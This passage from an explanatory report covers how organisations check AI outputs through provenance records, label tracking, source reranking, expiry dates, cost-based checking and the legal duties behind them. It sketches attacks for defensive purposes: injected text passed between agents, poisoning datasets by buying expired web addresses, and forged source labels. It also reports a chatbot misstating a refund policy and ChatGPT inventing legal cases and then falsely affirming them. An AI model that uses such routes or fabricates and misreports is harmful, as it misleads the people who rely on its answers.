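*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a larger loss of usefulness. In its test, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59, and 4 attacks succeeded against it. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may explain part of the gap.

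In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL exploited a handover between agents. One agent included outside text in its instructions to another, which treated the text as a trusted request. The label showing where the text came from was lost, just as a claim's origin is lost when an agent saves it as a note. When the researchers made the agents pass data separately from instructions, with its origin attached, no attack succeeded.

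None of these designs would remove many of the lender's 101 errors. The register is a trusted source, so its records carry the trusted label even when they are outdated. If the model misreads a record, its answer still carries that label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that tracking labels cannot guarantee safety against hallucinations or misinterpretations.

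### Provenance records and the 2025 guidance

Provenance records, by contrast, are for reconstructing afterwards what happened to an item. They are central to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), one of the US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), urged government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

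The guidance recommends that organisations sign the original version of their data, and that whoever changes the data signs the new version. Each change goes into a log that people can add to but whose existing entries they cannot alter. If an item turns out to be false, investigators can find out when it arrived and who last edited it.

For photographs, documents and other media, the guidance recommends content credentials, the kind of signed record that C2PA's standard defines. Each program that edits a file adds a signed record that refers to the earlier one. A reader's software can then trace the file's recorded history, but cannot establish whether its content is true.

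Hashes, the short digests that digital signatures rely on, can also protect datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. When the owner of an address lets it expire, anyone can buy it and replace the page. The guidance estimates that an attacker could often buy enough addresses to poison such a dataset for about US$1,000, and in one case for US$60. If the list includes a hash of each original page, the user's software can discard any page that no longer matches its hash, but it won't catch pages that were false from the start.

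For uncurated web collections, the guidance suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, but the check fails when the sites copy one another, just as two assistants that read the same register do not corroborate each other.

The agencies also recommend monitoring a system after it goes into use, because its inputs can change. If a supplier switched a field from miles to kilometres, for example, every signature would still be valid. The guidance says that slow changes in performance more likely reflect ordinary drift, while abrupt changes more likely indicate an attack. That is a rough guide at best, since the change of units, which is the guidance's own example, would cause an abrupt failure without an attacker.

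Most of this advice concerns data before a model uses it. If nobody tampered with the lender's records, signatures and hashes would catch none of the 101 errors. The guidance says that an AI output should generally have the same secrecy classification as its inputs. It has no equally simple rule for reliability, and an output can easily be less reliable than its inputs.

An organisation can also record the provenance of its AI system's outputs. For each answer, the lender's software could log the record's number and version, the time of retrieval, the model version and the exact text. Staff could use this log to tell whether an error began in the register or in the assistant, and to find other answers that relied on the same record.

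### Weighting search results by source

An organisation can also apply its judgement of sources during retrieval. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tests a simple way to do this. Search software scores documents by how closely their meaning matches the question. It then multiplies each of the 15 best scores by a weight for the type of source, and gives the model the five documents with the highest weighted scores. The researchers set the weights by judgement, at 0.95 for peer-reviewed articles, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

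A blog post with a match of 0.80 therefore scores 0.40, while a government page with a match of 0.60 scores 0.54 and ranks higher.

The test used 10 questions and 120 health documents, including 10 that the researchers had written to mislead. Relevant documents rose from 48% to 72% of the top five results. Planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and their share rose for two of the questions. Because the test used so few questions, the researchers treat the results as exploratory.

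The planted documents also carried accurate labels, such as "AI-generated". An attacker who labelled a false document "peer-reviewed" would receive the highest weight. The label should therefore come from something the document's author cannot edit, such as the authenticated channel the document arrived through. Even then, the weight does not depend on the document's age, so a government page from 2015 gets the same 0.90 as one from last week.

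### Expiry dates and approved purposes

Records need a separate check for age. An organisation can give each kind of entry an expiry date based on how fast the facts change and how many outdated entries it will tolerate. If 1% of companies replace their sole director each month and a lender accepts at most 2% outdated entries, it should refresh directors' names about every two months. A company's registration number can have a much later expiry date, or none.

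The expiry date has to stay attached to the data. If an assistant combines a director's name that expires in May with an address that expires in August, its summary should expire in May. This applies Biba's rule to time and prevents a summary saved in April from looking current when someone opens it in October.

When the date arrives, software can warn the user, fetch the record again, or withhold the answer until someone confirms it. A warning leaves the decision to someone who may be in a hurry, as the commanders preparing strikes on Iran reportedly were. Withholding the answer is safer but stops work whenever the supplier is slow, so an organisation might reserve it for uses in which an outdated fact could do serious harm.

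Approval can be limited by purpose in the same way. The lender might approve the register for addressing letters to directors but require a new review before anyone uses it to decide who can sign a loan. The reviewer would check whether the register contains the fact the new use needs, for the right date and in the right unit. A reviewer who checked this for Robodebt would have found that it used annual income to calculate fortnightly debts.

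A purpose review takes little work because an organisation does it once per use, not once per answer. It can find errors that comparing an answer with the record would miss because the two agree. But a change of purpose is hard to notice. Employees can ask a general assistant anything, and nobody files a request when a question about an address turns into one about authority to sign. Separate tools for separate purposes make the change easier to detect, but they are less convenient.

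### Samples, confirmation and corrections

An organisation also needs to know how often its assistant goes wrong, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of answers. If the lender compares 200 of the 1,000 answers with the register, it should expect to find about 15 of the assistant's own errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 4% and 11%. That is precise enough to distinguish this assistant from one that errs 1% of the time, but not from one that errs 6% of the time.

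The person who checks the sample should look up each company herself. If she opens the record that the assistant cited, she will miss cases where it retrieved the wrong company's record and copied it accurately. She should also confirm a smaller number of answers with the companies, to find outdated entries. Sampling gives an estimate of how common errors are, but most of the errors will remain because nobody has checked the other 800 answers.

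Each irreversible act needs its own confirmation, and the evidence for it must come from outside the chain that produced the output. The exporter from the payment example could check its own bank account before shipping the machine. It would then know whether the money had arrived, however the assistant had interpreted the code.

When an AI agent carries out the act, the software that executes it should enforce the check. One model used a checking tool in every trial when it had the option, but other text the model reads can override an instruction to "always confirm first."

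When a check does find an error, the correction has to travel back upstream. Otherwise the lender corrects one answer today and repeats the mistake tomorrow. A workable route has several steps:

1. The person who found the error reports it with her evidence.
2. Someone decides whether it began in the record, the retrieval or the wording.
3. If the record is at fault, the lender marks its own copy as disputed at once and notifies the register.
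4. The lender uses its log to find other answers based on the record, and tells the people who received them.
5. Someone confirms that the register has changed and that the assistant now retrieves the new version.

The analyst who noticed the school at Minab had no such route to the target database. Such a route also has risks, because a fraudster could use it to report a false change of director. Reports need checking like any other incoming data. An AI assistant's answer should never count as evidence against a record, because the assistant's errors could then end up in the register.

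### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every answer can take more time than the assistant saves. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to answer one of the lender's questions by hand and one minute with the assistant. The assistant saves 5,000 minutes on 1,000 questions. If the clerk also spends three minutes comparing each answer with the register and six minutes calling each company, the checks take 9,000 minutes, compared with 6,000 minutes to answer all the questions by hand.

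People who check constantly may not check carefully. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but someone who has approved fifty in a row is less likely to notice a dangerous one.

The objection is sound against checking everything everywhere, but organisations can choose. A check is worth making if

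chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × avoidable cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose comparing an answer with the register costs US$5. Checking 1,000 answers this way costs US$5,000 and catches 61 errors, so it is worthwhile if an uncaught error costs more than about US$82. An independent check costs US$10 per answer and catches 81 errors. It catches 20 more errors for an extra US$5,000, so it is worth choosing over the register comparison only if an uncaught error costs more than about US$250.

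A letter addressed to a former director might cost US$20 to correct, so sampling is enough. A delayed application might cost US$150, which justifies checking the register. A loan agreement with an invalid signature could cost far more than US$250, which justifies a call. If the lender samples 200 answers and makes a call for each of the 50 that lead to loans, the checks take 900 minutes, leaving 4,100 of the 5,000 minutes it saved.

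The avoidable cost of a mistake is lower if the mistake can be reversed. If a bank can reverse a mistaken US$1,000 payment for US$30, the mistake costs only US$30 when someone notices it in time. If half of such mistakes are not noticed in time, the average cost is US$515. An organisation can also make actions easier to reverse, for example by holding large payments for a day, so that it needs fewer checks beforehand.

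Flowsh, a system by Kim and colleagues, applies this distinction to AI agents that run commands on a computer. It holds an agent's changes to files in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies the safe ones automatically and asks the user about the rest. It has to stop an unsafe network request before it is sent, because nobody can take back information once another computer has received it.

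Flowsh tracks labels, which let it use 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task than a conventional restricted environment that required approval for every action it could not show to be safe. However, it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues found a similar benefit when they tested FIDES with OpenAI's o3-mini. FIDES needed about 19 approvals over the tasks it completed, compared with about 48 for an ordinary agent, and the two had similar completion rates. They also let users approve a source instead of each action. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once, but that approval covers all ten, so she has to be right about every one.

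The rule needs to be applied carefully when one mistake can repeat across many cases. Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to hundreds of thousands of people. A single wrong debt of A$2,600 may not seem to justify much checking, but the stakes of an automated decision are the combined stakes of all the cases it will affect. The calculation therefore needs a thorough check before anyone runs it at scale.

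The chance of an error is also an estimate, and often a poor one for rare errors. Where a mistake could kill someone, an organisation should use the highest error rate that its tests have not ruled out. It should also require independent confirmation, even when a cheaper check would satisfy the formula, because the formula's result is only as reliable as the monetary value someone has assigned to a life.

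## Who has the legal duty to check

When an organisation decides whether a check is worth the cost, it mostly counts the losses it would have to pay for. The law therefore affects how much organisations check. Some rules require a check, while others excuse an organisation from checking if it uses an approved source or process.

### How rules come to excuse checking

The Singapore ruling on the false letters of credit generally excused banks from checking who was behind an authenticated Swift message. Trade finance would be very slow if they had to check. But the ruling covers only the message the sender wrote. If an AI assistant misstates that message, the sending bank is not bound by the misstatement. Employees who have learned not to question Swift messages may not notice that they are now relying on the assistant's account of the message.

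A rule may also excuse a firm from checking something that someone else has already checked. In the UK, a bank that uses its parent company's model can rely on the group's validation of it under certain conditions, according to *PS6/23*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks. Other rules do not allow this, such as the UK money-laundering regulations, under which a bank cannot rely solely on the official register to identify a company's owners.

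Lawmakers wrote many such rules for people who would read the source themselves. A firm that puts an AI system between the source and the reader cannot safely assume that those rules still excuse it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. An assistant that explains payment messages probably would not count as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it.

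Three articles deal with data and checking.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Suitable data for training and testing | Records the system reads once it is in use |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand, question and override the system | Whether those people actually check |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent overseers, monitoring, and suitable input data where the deployer controls it | Input data that someone else controls |

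The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine where their data came from and what they assume it measures. Examining that assumption would have exposed the income averaging in Robodebt. The data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible for its purpose. But these duties cover only the data used to train, validate and test a system, not an outdated register entry that the finished system retrieves.

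The Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much. Awareness alone does not always prevent over-reliance, since the students whom Skitka trained about automation errors still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The article requires an actual check only for remote biometric identifications, such as face matches, which two competent people must each verify before the deployer acts on them. Lawmakers can waive even this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

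The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give overseers the training, authority and support they need. Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A lender that chooses which applicants' records to upload has this control, but it does not control what an official register contains. The duty does not mention accuracy. A separate article requires the system as a whole to be suitably accurate, but a provider can test that with correct records without learning how often a customer's records are wrong.

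Under Article 26, a bank fulfils its duty to monitor a high-risk system if it complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the bank still has separate duties to assign competent overseers and provide suitable input data.

### When these duties begin

None of the duties in these three articles applies yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the delay law in July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the delay happened partly because of problems with the technical standards that companies need.

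| High-risk systems | Earlier date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the date these requirements begin to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. A credit-scoring tool that a bank starts using in November 2027 could therefore run for years without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

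The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to all AI systems. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they need only take measures to support that knowledge.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act is wrong to make only providers responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, because its causes include motivation and workplace organisation, which the deployer controls. A provider cannot give a clerk more time per case, for example. The duty will also be hard to enforce, because many decisions have no agreed right answer that would show whether a reviewer relied on the system too much. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. This would help most if the standards also covered deployers' working conditions.

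### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have long issued guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The main US guidance dated from 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than US$30 billion in assets.

The principles in the guidance apply to data that a bank buys as well as to complete models. According to the guidance, good practice is for the bank or an outside expert to validate a vendor's product. The bank should understand the product's design and the data behind it, and keep comparing its results with what actually happens. The same principles apply even if the vendor has a good reputation or refuses to reveal its code, data or methods. Banks should also consider whether several models depend on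 the same data, which could make them all fail together.

However, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and it also excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. It therefore covers a statistical model that estimates a company's chance of default, but not an assistant that explains payment messages or a calculation like Robodebt's. Banks have to choose their own controls for the tools it excludes.

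Supervisors have since begun to examine what the guidance left out. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cited a Reuters report that they had started asking about AI during routine bank examinations. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had excluded AI agents from their guidance.

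In the autumn, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence" in the framework, following a recent presidential order. The framework covers data governance and vendors, and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. The OCC observes that a simple agent with permission to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that standard, a payment assistant needs much closer scrutiny once it can release money, even if its summaries have been reliable. But the framework mostly describes what banks "could" or "may" do, leaving them considerable discretion.

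The UK's principles do not exclude generative AI by name. The Bank of England and the PRA call the principles technology-agnostic and say they deliberately included factors relevant to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*. The principles also cover the documentation of vendor models. However, the PRA says they apply only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. In April 2026 the PRA extended the principles to the models these firms use in stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a crisis (Lagan, *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*). Smaller banks without that permission are not subject to the principles, even if they buy the same AI products.

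### How tribunals have treated reliance

In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a policy page where the airline stated that it did not give such refunds after travel. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

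In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy through the link in the chatbot's answer. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

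The link to a correct source therefore did not shift the duty to check from Air Canada to its customer. The ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada was also responsible for both the policy and the chatbot, so the ruling does not settle who pays when a bank's assistant, built by a vendor, misreads another bank's message.

Courts have been much stricter with professionals who rely on AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm US$5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and got the false answer that they could be found in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two reputable legal databases. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a Canadian judge ordered a lawyer to pay costs and review her other files.

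Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts treat filings with AI-invented material as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by a tool. They cite a public database that had recorded 1,434 cases of such material in legal proceedings worldwide by 14 May 2026. That count does not show what share of filings contain invented material.

The 2026 cases involving CoCounsel and a Westlaw AI tool are the most relevant to trusted sources, because both products draw on established legal databases. Using such a product does not excuse a lawyer from reading the cited cases. Sanctions enforce the lawyer's duty to the court, but do not settle whether the vendor must compensate the lawyer.

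A customer may therefore be entitled to rely on an answer that a professional would have to check. The bank employee in the payment example uses a vendor's product, as a customer would, but she represents the bank to the exporter, so the bank would find it hard to blame the assistant.

### Who should bear the duty

Data suppliers are best placed to prevent false and outdated records. A registrar that corrects one entry protects everyone who uses it, while a thousand lenders would each have to find the error themselves. In the lender example, however, the register caused only 25 of the 101 wrong answers. A supplier also cannot foresee every use of its data. If it had to pay for every downstream loss, it might start charging for a free register or stop publishing parts of it.

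The assistant caused the other 76 errors, and its developer has the best chance of reducing them. The developer can test the product on far more cases than any one customer can, knows design details that customers cannot inspect, and can improve the product for every customer at once. But it does not know whether a bank will use an answer to address a letter or approve a loan, and it cannot make the bank's employees read the original record.

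The deploying organisation has this knowledge because it decides what the output is for, how much time employees have to check it, and whether a payment waits for confirmation. An injured customer can also easily identify the organisation, as Moffatt could identify Air Canada. The objection is that a small lender cannot examine a proprietary model, and may respond to the duty by making a clerk sign off on answers she cannot check.

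On balance, the deployer should be the first party held responsible when its decisions harm people, because it chose to rely on the system and can stop an action before it takes effect. This is fair only if developers have to disclose measured error rates for the tasks they advertise, and if deployers can recover losses from errors that reasonable checks would have missed. Suppliers should have a narrower duty to correct records promptly and state how old the records are.

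### When contracts disclaim accuracy

Contracts often allocate losses differently. A data supplier may offer its feed "as is", and an AI developer may limit its liability to a year's fees. Suppose the exporter loses a machine worth US$200,000 because the assistant misread a payment message. Swift delivered the correct message, so it owes nothing for the misreading. The developer's contract limits its liability to US$30,000. The bank bears the remaining US$170,000, unless its terms make the exporter responsible for confirming payment.

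Such limits can also discourage worthwhile checks. If this error happens once in 1,000 enquiries, it costs US$200 per enquiry on average, so a US$100 check that always catches it would be worth making. But the developer bears only US$30 of that average loss, so it has little financial reason to pay for the check. The bank has a reason to pay only if it expects to bear most of the remaining loss. The exporter can look at its own account, but someone refused a loan because of a misread record may never learn what went wrong.

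EU law fills part of this gap. A provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools, services or components must agree in writing what information and technical access they will share, and the Omnibus lets authorities fine those that do not. The list of what these companies supply does not mention data, so a data supplier could argue that it is not covered. A firm that adapts an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use becomes its provider. The original developer must then normally help with documentation and disclose known limitations, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

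A new EU product liability directive makes developers liable for defective software that injures people or damages their property, and contracts cannot exclude this liability. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. It does not cover purely financial losses or claims by companies, so it would not help the exporter.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has acted against developers for exaggerated marketing. Its January 2025 order against DoNotPay required the company to pay US$193,000 for advertising, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. Such enforcement discourages false promises, but a developer can avoid it by promising very little.

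Insurance may not cover the loss either. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. A large bank could negotiate with the vendor for a higher liability limit and a right to test the product. A small lender will often have to accept the vendor's standard terms, so before signing it should find out which errors it would pay for and whether it could detect them.
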